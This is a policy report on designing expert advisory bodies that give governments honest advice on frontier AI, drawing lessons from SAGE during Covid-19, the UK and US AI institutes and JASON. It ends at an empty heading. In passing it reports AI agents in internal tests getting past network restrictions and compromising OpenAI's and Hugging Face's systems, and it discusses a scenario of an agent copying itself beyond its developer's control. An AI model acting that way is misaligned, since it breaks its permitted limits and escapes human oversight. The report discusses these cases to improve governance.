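# Designing Expert Advisory Bodies That Give Governments Honest Advice on Frontier AI

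## What technical advisory bodies do, and why frontier AI tests them

A technical advisory body is a group of experts that informs a government's decisions but has no power to make them. Such groups already advise governments in areas such as food, road safety and building design. Governments now want such groups for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that developers build on them. Ministers and legislators have to decide whether to license these systems, restrict them, buy them or leave them alone, and few can judge the technical claims for themselves. The United Nations (2026) described governments as making consequential decisions "under great uncertainty" when it announced the first report of its new scientific panel on AI in July.

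Advisory bodies are easy to confuse with regulators, auditors and lobbies. A regulator can order a company to act and punish it for refusing. An auditor checks an organisation's account of itself against the evidence, and a lobby argues for the interests of whoever pays it. Under the UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), members of an advisory committee sit as individuals with a duty to the public interest, even if their expertise comes from an industry or a campaign group.

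In this report, the sponsor is the agency or legislature that pays for an advisory body or holds its contract. A commission is a formal request from government for advice on a stated question.

Advisory bodies are limited by their lack of power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that a right to warn, audit or publish a report about an AI system falls short of control, because control requires an identifiable person who can stop the system. That seems right, and it means even perfect advice has no effect until someone with authority acts on it.

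Honest advice is accurate, complete enough for the minister to decide, and open about doubt and disagreement, and advisers give it even when the sponsor would rather not hear it. Completeness is probably the easiest of these to overlook. Scrupulous people can write a report that is true in every sentence but leaves out the option that mattered, and something close to that happened in Britain in March 2020.

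### From question to decision

Suppose a minister wants to know whether the next generation of AI models will be able to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Someone must first turn the question into a formal request for advice. Advisers then gather evidence, deliberate and write up their findings, and someone briefs the minister, who makes a decision. Honesty can be lost at any of these steps, usually without anyone intending it.

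The fullest recent record of how such bodies work comes from the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report by its chair, Hallett (2025), draws on evidence from the ministers and scientists who worked with the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE).

Problems often began with the requests to SAGE and its sub-groups, some of which were too narrow and others too vague. Patrick Vallance, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, said that departments asked questions "too granular for the evidence that was available", and the modellers were overwhelmed with requests to simulate very specific policies. The advisers also often did not know what the government was trying to achieve. John Edmunds, an epidemic modeller, told the inquiry that the modelling group was slow to study lockdowns in detail because it was unclear whether such radical measures were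 politically acceptable. On this account, the modellers kept their work within what they guessed ministers would accept, without anyone having to forbid the subject. An AI panel could similarly never examine a licensing scheme because it assumed no government would adopt it.

One defence is to let advisers choose some of their own questions. The Scottish Government's Covid-19 advisory group eight times gave advice that nobody had requested, and its chair, Andrew Morris, considered that freedom a strength.

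Advisers next need evidence. For the question about hacking, the best evidence would be test results on unreleased models, which the developers hold. If a government department withholds information, the UK code says that the secretariat, the officials who run the committee's business, should tell the chair and explain why. The code gives the committee no power over companies. The committee can still record in its report which requests for information were refused and the reasons given, and flag any outside material it relied on without reviewing.

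Deliberation depends heavily on who takes part. Vallance acknowledged a tendency to invite experts the organisers already knew. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought the dominance of two London institutions had made the modelling advice less robust. The tendency to invite familiar experts is likely to be stronger in AI, because only a handful of organisations train the largest models.

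SAGE's official output was its minutes, which its secretariat wrote as a consensus statement. This gave a single agreed account of what the experts thought the evidence showed, but it left out minority views and only occasionally rated confidence. Hallett still judged that the consensus method worked on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, had argued that a prime minister who received a range of opinions would just ask which one to believe. Drafting can also introduce bias, because secretariats usually come from the sponsor's own staff. The UK Government code therefore requires them to guard against this when they prepare papers and report discussions.

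Advice can be lost or misunderstood at the briefing. Vallance and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, tried to convey the spread of opinion to the prime minister, Boris Johnson, in person, but this helped only those who were present or saw a good note of the meeting. In July 2020 Vallance wrote in a private diary that Johnson "struggled with the whole concept of doubling times", which anyone briefing a minister on AI progress will also need to explain. Advisers cannot correct a minister's misreading if they never hear how their advice was understood, and they heard little back. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said its advice "often appeared to disappear into a black hole".

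The decision belongs to the minister. Under the UK Government's *Principles of scientific advice to government*, advisers work free from political interference and accept that elected governments weigh many things besides science. British ministers blurred this division of responsibility in the spring of 2020 by saying that they were "following the science", a phrase they used in some form at 15 of 30 press conferences in a single month. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated the course. So even when advisers give ministers honest advice, the public can still get a false account of it. The remedy in the UK Government's *Good practice guidelines for science advisory committees* is for government to explain its reasons publicly, particularly when a decision looks inconsistent with the scientific advice.

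### Brokers and advocates

All this leaves open how far advisers should go. They might stop at the facts, set out options, or argue for one of them. The political scientist Roger Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, an essay series on the ideas of the book *The Honest Broker*, separates these roles. A science arbiter answers questions that scientific methods can settle. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single outcome. An honest broker clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to the decision-maker, rather as a travel website shows where a customer could go. (There is also the pure scientist, who stays out of policy altogether, and who Pielke suspects may not exist.)

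On the hacking question, an arbiter would report how well current models do on realistic tests and how far those results carry over to the next generation. A broker would also set out the likely benefits and drawbacks of compulsory testing, restricted access, faster repair of vulnerable networks and doing nothing. An advocate would make the case for compulsory testing. Adler (2007) points out in *Devaluing Science*, a review of the book, that the broker engages with the decision just as openly as the advocate does.

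In the book's closing chapter, Pielke (2007) calls open advocacy a "noble role" in a democracy. The danger is stealth advocacy, where an expert presents a preferred policy as though it were a scientific finding. In frontier AI, both a company scientist who thinks regulation would do harm and a researcher who thinks catastrophe is likely may be tempted to do this. Pielke thinks committees do better than individuals at both arbitration and brokering, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy question.

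Not everyone accepts that a neutral broker can exist. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science, discusses the political scientist Charles Lindblom's view that all analysis serves some constituency. On that view, the most one can ask for is a thoughtful partisan who admits to being one and still helps to solve the common problem. The objection has some force because choosing which options to list is already a judgement, as the slow start on modelling lockdowns showed. But it seems a better argument for having advisers declare their values, and for including people with different values on the same committee, than for abandoning the distinction.

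Advisory bodies fall at different points on this scale. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts to synthesise the evidence on general-purpose AI. It makes no specific policy recommendations (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *International AI safety report 2026*, 2025), so it sits nearer the arbiter's end. Hallett wanted advice in future emergencies to be closer to brokering, with advisers setting out several options and advice on each, and ministers choosing between them.

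### Why frontier AI is a hard case

Advising on Covid-19 was hard, even though universities employed many of the leading experts and the virus was not a trade secret. With frontier AI, a few companies hold much of the evidence and expertise. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the risk report that the developer Anthropic issued in February 2026. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because an internal survey of model use gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had given the reviewers a confidential supplement and a version of the report with five passages that the public version leaves out. A government scientist working from the public text would have had less evidence and no obvious way to know how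 much was missing.

The evidence also goes out of date quickly. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, with clearly better results on practical tasks. Mythos, a model with dramatic hacking abilities, followed two months later. If a committee had begun work on the minister's question when Opus 4.5 was new, its answer could have been out of date before its second meeting.

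Advisory bodies work at very different speeds. One of SAGE's modelling chairs estimated that reaching consensus took two days at most. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete an assessment, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's AI panel is due to report every year and can issue short briefs in between, though the briefs get less scientific scrutiny.

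Some findings are dangerous to publish. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A complete technical account of how the agents did this would help defenders close the holes but also give attackers a working method. Leaving the method out protects against that, but it also gives outside experts less evidence with which to check the conclusion.

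Experts disagree about the largest risks far more than is usual in most fields. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next ten years at more than one in ten. His estimate shows that warnings can come from company employees as well as outsiders. Leaders of several large AI companies said that month that the pace was too fast. Others in the industry, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, replied that companies should get the engineering right internally rather than slow down. Advisers on an epidemic can often narrow a dispute by waiting two weeks for hospital figures, but there are no equivalent data for an event that has never happened.

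The UN seems to have expected such splits. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's mandate as documenting scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

### Four models and five questions

Governments have tried several ways of organising expert advice, and four of them matter most here.

- SAGE puts the advisers inside government. The UK's Chief Scientific Adviser appoints its members for a particular emergency, and the group gives ministers a single source of scientific advice, as the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)* explains.
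- JASON is a group of mostly academic US scientists that dates from around 1960 and chooses its own members. It studies technical questions for defence and other agencies, often with access to secrets.
- The Office of Technology Assessment, or OTA, belonged to the legislature. It advised the US Congress from the early 1970s until it lost its funding in 1995.
- The newest model is the panel that works in public, such as the UN's panel and the European Union's scientific panel on AI. The UN's panel publishes assessments for all governments at once, while the EU's may send the European Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model.

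Advisory bodies differ in how they answer five design questions. The first is who controls the advisers by appointing, paying and, if necessary, dismissing them. The second is how to handle conflicts of interest, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the firms that build them. The other three are how much to keep secret, how to treat dissent, and how to tell a minister that the advisers are unsure. The answers constrain one another. For example, when advisers accept secrecy in exchange for access, it is harder for outsiders to learn whether the advisers disagreed.

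## Advisers inside government who speak with one voice: SAGE and the AI institutes

The case for putting advisers inside government is that ministers listen to people they know and that insiders can act quickly. Patrick Vallance's actions in January 2020 are probably the best evidence for it. On 3 January, as Chief Scientific Adviser, he asked officials to watch the new coronavirus in China. On 22 January he convened SAGE on his own initiative, the same day that the World Health Organization's emergency committee first met about the virus. A week later the government was planning around a worst case of more than 800,000 deaths. When Vallance worried that the prime minister's office was not paying enough attention, he went directly to Boris Johnson's chief adviser, which a university scientist might not have been able to do. The chief adviser had a briefing the next working day.

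This account comes from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) in its closing submission to the Covid-19 Inquiry. GO-Science runs SAGE's secretariat, so it was defending its own work. It argued that nobody had shown the inquiry "a convincing alternative" for advising ministers in a pandemic.

Johnson, Vallance and Chris Whitty seem to have trusted one another. Vallance and Whitty spoke several times a day and agreed on the vast majority of their advice, and Johnson told Hallett that they had presented the science in the way most useful to politicians. Working inside government also helped them get data. The national survey that tracked Covid-19 infections grew out of requests from Vallance and SAGE, after the public health agency could not supply the data they needed. But SAGE's modellers had sought hospital data for some time before they got it in March 2020, and Vallance said of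 that period, "We were, to a significant extent, flying blind."

The other advantage is that ministers get a single answer. Whitty described SAGE's product as a "single integrated view of the science provided by multiple disciplines". Without one, a minister hears separately from a virologist, a modeller and a psychologist, and has to combine their advice alone. A minister asking whether an AI model can break into defended networks would have the same problem with model testers, network engineers and intelligence analysts.

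### How SAGE works

SAGE exists only during emergencies. Under the UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), COBR activates it. COBR is the committee of ministers and officials that runs the response to the most serious crises. Besides Covid-19, it has used SAGE for swine flu in 2009, the volcanic ash cloud of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the Salisbury attack of 2018.

The Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs SAGE, and the Chief Medical Officer for England may co-chair in a health emergency. They work with the secretariat to invite experts suited to the current questions. Participants debate the evidence, while observers from government departments listen, ask for clarification if needed, and report back to their organisations. Sub-groups do the detailed work on subjects such as modelling or behaviour, and SAGE reviews it as a fast substitute for journal peer review.

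The COBR secretariat commissioned SAGE's work at first, and from May 2020 a Covid-19 Taskforce in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government, did so. Sub-groups could also start their own work, and the modellers often did. After each meeting, SAGE's secretariat drafted the minutes, the co-chairs signed them off, and officials circulated them across government. Vallance and Whitty often went straight from SAGE to a meeting of ministers and gave the advice aloud before the minutes arrived. All of SAGE's contact with decision-makers went through the two of them.

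Nobody had designed this system for a long crisis. SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed, mostly without pay. GO-Science had about 70 staff when the pandemic began.

### Whom to invite, what to ask and what to tell them

Hallett's report of November 2025 found that most of SAGE's weaknesses lay in how the scientists and the government worked together, including how members were recruited. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first invitation list with the secretariat, and had no systematic way to check that it included a wide enough range of people. Lucy Yardley, who co-chaired the behavioural science group, said it had no time early on to search for members, and that only people who could get away from their jobs and homes could contribute much. Scotland's advisory group also grew out of existing networks, and had no direct expertise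 in health economics or ethics.

Whitty's defence was that a group with every viewpoint would be "impossibly large" and its members would have less time to challenge the science. Hallett accepted this danger and proposed finding people in advance, through a register of willing experts that GO-Science would refresh with open calls for applications. The government agreed to about half of this. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), published in March, GO-Science already had a register and would refresh its selection methods during the year. Open calls were only a "longer-term ambition", because there might be many applicants to assess. That is a fair worry for a register that has to cover everything from epidemics to nuclear accidents, but a much weaker one for a single field like AI. The Cabinet Office left open the option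 of calls aimed at known gaps, which would be manageable in AI.

Departments compounded the problem of vague or over-detailed commissions by sending requests directly to the sub-groups. Catherine Noakes, who chaired the group on how the virus spreads indoors and outdoors, recalled requests with "almost impossible timescales". Whitty thought a central clearing house, with senior scientists and officials sorting the requests, would have helped from the start. GO-Science and the Taskforce set up something similar in the summer of 2020.

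The lack of feedback was easier to excuse, because Vallance and Whitty deliberately did not pass ministers' private discussions on to SAGE. This made it harder for the scientists to tailor their advice to what ministers wanted, but it also meant they did not know what the advice was for. Yardley said it was "almost entirely a matter of guesswork" which decisions SAGE had affected. Vallance accepted that he and Whitty could have done better at telling the sub-groups how SAGE and ministers had used their work. Although the advisers were shielded from political pressure, they were left to guess what it was, and in March 2020 some of them guessed wrongly.

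### The slow start on lockdown

Work on measures to reduce contact between people began in January 2020. On 25 February SAGE considered a package of measures that, judging by other countries' experience, had a realistic chance of bringing the R number (the average number of people each case infects) down to about 1. By early March the measures under discussion included closing schools, isolating whole households and social distancing for everyone. GO-Science points out that together these came close to what people later called lockdown. On its account, the scientists were not responsible for any time Britain lost in February.

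John Edmunds, however, gave evidence that uncertainty about what was politically acceptable had slowed the modelling of lockdown. Ministers had given a general direction to protect the vulnerable, keep the health service from collapsing and leave the rest of society as open as possible. They had not said how much disruption they would tolerate or what they had ruled out. Hallett concluded that the lack of clear objectives and "red lines" made the advisers conservative about what they modelled.

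These accounts are compatible. A minister can see from a list of measures what is available, but also needs to know when to impose them, for how long, and what will happen when they end. GO-Science seems only half right to treat the choice between voluntary and compulsory measures as a policy matter outside SAGE's remit. It is for ministers to decide whether to compel people, but whether voluntary measures would be enough is largely an empirical question, and the scientists made quick progress on it once they had data. Modelling suggested that people had to cut their contacts outside the home by 75% to get R below 1. Surveys on 17 and 18 March, just after Johnson had asked the public to keep apart voluntarily, suggested that people had cut them by around 40%. Johnson announced a compulsory lockdown on 23 March.

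It is hard to say how much harm the slow start did. The shortage of data would have delayed the decision anyway, and most of the witnesses who thought in hindsight that the measures should have come sooner said they should have come days, rather than weeks, earlier. But even a delay of days mattered because infections were growing exponentially.

The AI equivalent would be a panel that never analyses a pause in training or a ban on a model's release. Its members would know that the government wants AI to drive growth, and they would spend their time on things that looked achievable, such as testing standards and incident reporting. They would not work out what test result would justify a ban, whether officials could enforce it once other people had copies of the model, or what would happen to a hospital that already relied on it. If something then went badly wrong, a minister would want those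 answers the same day.

The US Commerce Department already took this kind of step in 2026, when it blocked two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the US government's model testers, attributes the decision to "a war of influence" among people the president listens to. An advisory panel that had treated a ban as unthinkable would have had no advice ready.

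The easiest remedy is probably for the government to ask for the full range of options when it commissions advice, including ones the minister dislikes, and to give advisers the right to add more. Telling advisers what the government wants also helps. From December 2020 the head of the Covid-19 Taskforce attended SAGE, which gave the scientists a better sense of "what could be conceivable policy" and made their advice more useful. But the official's presence could also lead advisers to drop an option sooner if that official thinks it inconceivable. A minister who wants to exclude an option should have to do so in writing, so that everyone knows who made the choice.

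### When ministers do not ask

Two contrasting episodes show how much the inside model depends on the people at the top. In early 2021 the government commissioned SAGE to advise on a safe route out of the third lockdown. The aim was clear and the data were much better. The advisers could explain that ministers would need about five weeks between steps to see how each had affected infections. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group and later succeeded Vallance, credited "a good understanding about what the government wanted to achieve".

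In July 2020 the government announced Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme that subsidised restaurant meals, without telling SAGE or Vallance beforehand. SAGE had already made clear that more indoor mixing between households would raise the risk of infection, so its advice would have been easy to predict. In October ministers introduced three tiers of local restrictions. Vallance and Whitty learned of the plan shortly before it took effect. Vallance wrote to the head of the civil service that cases would probably keep rising, but ministers went ahead.

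Insiders therefore have access only when ministers want them to have it. But the record does not support the suspicion that they tell ministers what ministers want to hear. In June 2020 Vallance and Whitty warned a committee of ministers that its reopening plan was "treading the line between high risk and being foolhardy". GO-Science maintains that it would have been improper for them to object to the restaurant scheme once ministers had approved it. That seems too strict. Telling ministers that a scheme will spread the virus is still scientific advice after they have approved it, and they can still reject that advice.

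### "Following the science"

SAGE's closeness to ministers also made it hard for the public to tell where the advice stopped and the decision began. Ministers encouraged the confusion by often claiming to be "following the science". Whitty told the inquiry that the idea was "a misunderstanding, and potentially a misleading one", and Vallance said it "elided the advice with the policy". McLean thought the press conferences had made the confusion worse, because science advisers stood next to the politicians and nobody represented any other kind of evidence.

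In June 2020 SAGE advised that being one metre from another person carried two to ten times the risk of being two metres away, though with a lot of uncertainty. The government still cut its distancing guideline from two metres to one. It then published a review explaining that it had also considered the economic cost of the longer distance and the effect on businesses. Even people who disagreed with the decision could see who had made it and why.

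The government also had no equivalent of SAGE for economics. The Treasury was its main source of economic analysis, and the Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that the department had no estimate of the jobs or output that would be lost with or without a lockdown. So the "single integrated view" covered only the science, and ministers had to weigh it against far less developed economic analysis.

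The equivalent phrase for AI would be "government experts have tested the model and found it safe." A test can show what a model did under certain conditions. Whether the remaining risk is worth taking is a political decision, and the testers should refuse to let a minister present that decision as theirs.

Despite this, Hallett concluded that SAGE "did work well" and that "fundamental change is not required". The evidence seems to support that conclusion for a pandemic. But frontier AI is more like a standing problem with occasional emergencies, and governments have set up permanent bodies to deal with it.

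### The AI institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, told Parliament in a written answer in March 2026 that it studies capabilities that could help AI systems evade human control, as well as the tendency of models to act against their developers' intentions. It also supports outside research on these problems through the Alignment Project, a consortium with up to £27 million to distribute.

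The institute belonged to the science department until July 2026. The UK government then broke up that department and moved the institute into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as the government's *Machinery of Government changes* sets out. If the case for SAGE is right, this is an improvement, because the institute's findings can reach decision-makers more directly.

It shares that office with the AI Taskforce, which Vallance chairs. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, Vallance reports directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. Narayan, who now attends Cabinet, leads the Taskforce, which answers to him and to the head of the civil service. Its job is to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and on getting public services to use AI. The government modelled it on the Vaccines Taskforce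 of 2020, which had a product to deliver, so the AI Taskforce is not an advisory body. Vallance told the inquiry that "science advisers advise and ministers decide", but his new post at least partly involves deciding.

Having him there has advantages, since few people have more experience of dealing with badly framed questions on a scientific committee or explaining graphs to a prime minister. But the arrangement is a worry because a finding that a model is dangerous now goes to an office with a strong interest in getting AI adopted. There is no evidence that anyone has softened such a finding, but Hallett objected to a similar structure in Northern Ireland without waiting for proof of harm. The chief medical officer there, Michael McBride, advised ministers while also being responsible for policy in the health department, and he told the inquiry that it almost seemed as if he was "trying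 to wear two hats". Hallett found it difficult to see how his advice could be free of the department's interests, and recommended making the post independent, with no managerial duties.

The same reasoning would give the AI Security Institute its own route to the Cabinet, separate from the Taskforce. In its July announcements, the government set out the Taskforce's reporting lines but said only where the institute would now sit. During Covid-19, somebody had the job of reconciling the experts' advice before it reached the prime minister. The government left unclear who would produce that single view on AI. Ministers could now hear about AI from Vallance, the institute and McLean, whom the Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* names as the current holder of that post.

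The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was recently renamed and is now abbreviated CAISSI. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department, and tests models before release under agreements with their developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then NIST had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the administration's AI plan. NIST says the centre's duties also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The people who judge whether American models are dangerous must therefore also protect the market for them.

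Being inside government has not brought CAISI much influence. Its head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do before the Commerce Department blocked it, and his staff seem to have tested it only days earlier. Transformer concluded that these evaluations had little effect on the outcome. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July, three months after he was selected for the post. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the centre still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research. It must have stopped fairly recently, because NIST lists an entry on a Chinese model that came out in mid-August.

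So CAISI had the access to unreleased models that an outside panel would want, but apparently nobody who could do what Vallance did and make the president's circle listen. A bill in Congress would at least make the centre harder to reshape by directive. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had approved a measure to put the centre into law. Under the draft text from the House Science Committee (2026), developers would enter testing agreements voluntarily, and the centre could run classified and unclassified evaluations.

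### A precautionary SAGE for AI

Neither institute is an emergency committee. In February 2026 a parliamentary question asked what mechanisms the UK had for coordinating preparations across government for a loss of control over AI, meaning a system that people can no longer correct or shut down. In reply, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, cited the institute's research and the Alignment Project, and said that the government would legislate where the evidence showed serious gaps. He named no coordinating mechanism. Research like the institute's may make an incident less likely, but it does not determine who would take charge during one. The Cabinet Office wrote in March 2026 that officials had drafted an operational plan for each "catastrophic risk", including the structures that would run the response. If one of those plans covers AI, it would have been an obvious answer to the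 parliamentary question.

The UK has a tool that would fit, the "precautionary SAGE", which the Chief Scientific Adviser may call to consider the science of an escalating or imminent risk before COBR has had to meet. Vallance's meeting of 22 January 2020 was one. GO-Science's *Precautionary SAGE* (2025) describes a more recent one, on foot-and-mouth disease, as a preparatory discussion of a potential outbreak. Vets, scientists and policy experts reviewed the evidence and listed further questions the government might need to ask if the disease arrived. Calling such a meeting does not commit anyone to a full SAGE, which only the Cabinet Office can request.

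Nothing in the rules prevents doing this for AI. The SAGE guidance applies to every kind of emergency and lists industry experts as possible advisers. It also allows a separate sub-group of security-cleared members whose conclusions are not published. McLean could convene a meeting on, say, an AI agent that has copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control. Participants would have to work out how anyone would notice, which companies could cut off its access to computing power, and how long that would take. After the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, this scenario is no more speculative than the arrival of a disease that has not yet reached the country.

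A potential outbreak of foot-and-mouth was enough to meet the test of an "escalating or imminent" risk, so AI might meet it too. SAGE's main limitation is that it is for emergencies. Slower questions, such as whether to license frontier developers or how much testing to require of them, may never bring COBR into session, and they need advisers who stay in place between crises.

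## Outside scientists with clearances who choose their own members: JASON

JASON has advised US agencies since 1960 without waiting for an emergency. It has nearly closed twice, when the Pentagon office that funded it stopped doing so. Its defenders count its willingness to risk closure in its favour. A staff scientist who tells an agency director that a favourite project cannot work may damage their career, and a contractor may lose the next contract. A tenured professor who goes back to a university in September has much less to lose. The science writer Finkbeiner (2011) writes in *JASON past, present, and future* that a government needs an adviser "independent enough to divorce you" if it wants disinterested advice on defence.

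JASON's sponsors gave a hypothetical example. A director wants a technology that turns out not to work, and asks the agency's own advisory board about it. The board is reluctant to end the project, so it recommends more research. The director suspects the board is being polite and goes to JASON, because giving JASON an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion".

The Pentagon cancelled an army rail gun after JASON found that making it small enough for a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs. Peter Zimmerman, a former arms-control official at the State Department, paid $20,000 for a review of the "hafnium bomb", which was supposed to fit the power of a small atomic bomb into something like a hand grenade. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats* recounts that the reviewers found fatal flaws and Congress soon ended the programme. In 2008 intelligence staff asked JASON whether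 high-frequency gravitational waves mattered for national security. JASON answered that the proposed applications were "fundamentally wrong" and that there could be no threat, according to its report in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*.

JASON's members think they are most useful on secret research. Small, isolated groups of government scientists do this work and cannot send it out for peer review, so mistakes can go uncorrected for a long time. Review by outside scientists with clearances is the closest substitute. AI companies' research on unreleased models has much the same problem.

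Most of this evidence comes from members and satisfied customers, and JASON does not formally track what happens to its studies. A former intelligence official told Defense News that in more than a decade of work they had come across one JASON study, and that its findings "didn't really represent reality". That is also an anecdote, and nobody has the data to settle the matter.

### How JASON works

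About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, founded JASON after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Panofsky, a member for four decades, explained in *The Jasons* (2006) that a steering committee of members picks new ones. Members stay as long as they like unless the group's management asks them to leave. When the biochemist Gerald Joyce was about to become head in 2011, he had been a member for 14 years, which was still below the median. JASON had 30 to 40 members then. A Pentagon notice from May 2026, listed on the federal contract tracker HigherGov as *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, puts the number at about 70, though the counts may differ in whether they include semi-retired senior advisers.

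Members meet in Washington in the spring to set the agenda, then spend about six weeks in the summer working in La Jolla, California. They insist on specific, answerable questions and work from equations and scientific first principles. They decline to give policy advice and do not think they can do useful social science. In Pielke's terms, they are science arbiters. The physicist Roy Schwitters, a member since 1995, thought the weeks of working together set JASON apart from an ordinary review committee. In 2004, members were paid $850 a day and could have made ten times as much consulting for industry.

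The non-profit MITRE Corporation handles JASON's travel, money and security. The Pentagon holds an umbrella contract with MITRE that buys no research by itself. An agency that wants a study adds a "task order", which works like a small contract of its own, as an official explained to Aftergood (2019) in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. This makes JASON easy to hire, and agencies as far from defence as the Census Bureau have hired it. It also means one Pentagon office can cut off every other customer by letting the umbrella contract lapse.

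Members hold top-secret clearances. The managing contractor must maintain a secure facility and handle clearances for the most tightly restricted programmes, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026), a summary of the May notice.

Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* points out that the agency that commissions a study owns the report. The agency therefore largely decides who sees it, and JASON usually can't share its honest advice with anyone else. In 2011 between half and three-quarters of the studies were classified. Unclassified reports may also be withheld. The Department of Agriculture refused to release one on estimating crop production, and officials classified another, on satellite performance, after a freedom of information request for it.

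### Vietnam

JASON's best-known work came out of the Vietnam War. After one of its studies showed that American bombing was ineffective, members looked for another way to stop North Vietnamese troops and supplies from moving south under the jungle canopy. They proposed an electronic barrier, in which aircraft would drop sensors along the infiltration routes and the United States would bomb whatever movement the sensors detected. According to Panofsky, the members meant the barrier to reduce the violence. The military never fully deployed it, and the Air Force diverted the sensors to relieve the siege of Khe Sanh and to help the bombing campaign continue.

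When JASON's part in this became public, members faced protests on their home campuses, some of them ugly. Panofsky repeats a joke about a physicist sentenced to the guillotine who, after the blade jams for two other prisoners and they go free, offers to explain what is wrong with it. The charge of complicity seems fair to me in a limited sense, because the members knew they were designing a system for finding people to bomb and had no control over how the military would use it.

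The other Vietnam study began after the physicist Freeman Dyson overheard a senior Pentagon figure, in the spring of 1966, suggest using the occasional nuclear weapon to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson and three colleagues were so appalled that they decided to study the idea systematically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, by Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, assessed the military consequences of using such weapons, including what would happen if the other side used them on American bases. They concluded that using them offered "no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", as Kucia quotes in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam*.

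Steven Weinberg, one of the four, later admitted that they had largely expected this conclusion from the start. He would not have helped write the study otherwise, for ethical reasons that they left out of it. That comes close to what Pielke calls stealth advocacy. But generals were probably more likely to listen to an argument about vulnerable harbours and helicopter parks than to one about morality, and the argument still had to be sound on military grounds.

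Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at the institute that then managed JASON's contract, recalled that talk of using nuclear weapons in the war stopped after the report, as far as he knew. It is hard to say how much the report had to do with this. Dyson said in an interview for Web of Stories, an oral-history archive, that he did not know whether the original remark was serious. The study did not become public until the early 2000s, but its title had leaked long before, and colleagues in France and Italy who saw Dyson's name beside it assumed the worst.

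### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

In the 1990s the Clinton administration had to decide whether the United States could accept a ban on all nuclear test explosions. The technical question was whether the government could be confident, without testing, that ageing weapons would work. In 1995 JASON concluded that it could, and that a complete ban would harm security no more than one that permitted very small, undetectable explosions. Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty the following year, but the Senate voted against ratifying it in 1999.

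This is probably JASON's most influential study, and its conclusion was the one many members would have wanted. Panofsky believed that most members were "for arms control at heart", and that the military knew this and valued their objectivity anyway.

One reason to trust the 1995 conclusion is that JASON has kept going back to the evidence. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a review that Congress ordered, examined the weapons' plutonium cores and reported that the metal "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems so far do not cast doubt on present performance. It also found that some effects of ageing had begun to appear after 2010. It recommended building up the capacity to make new cores in case the country needs them, which supporters of arms control would not obviously want to recommend. It would still be better for a second group to check the work, and JASON itself asked for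 rigorous outside review of some of the statistics. Even the unclassified summary is labelled as restricted to the nuclear weapons agency and its contractors.

### The 2017 study of AI

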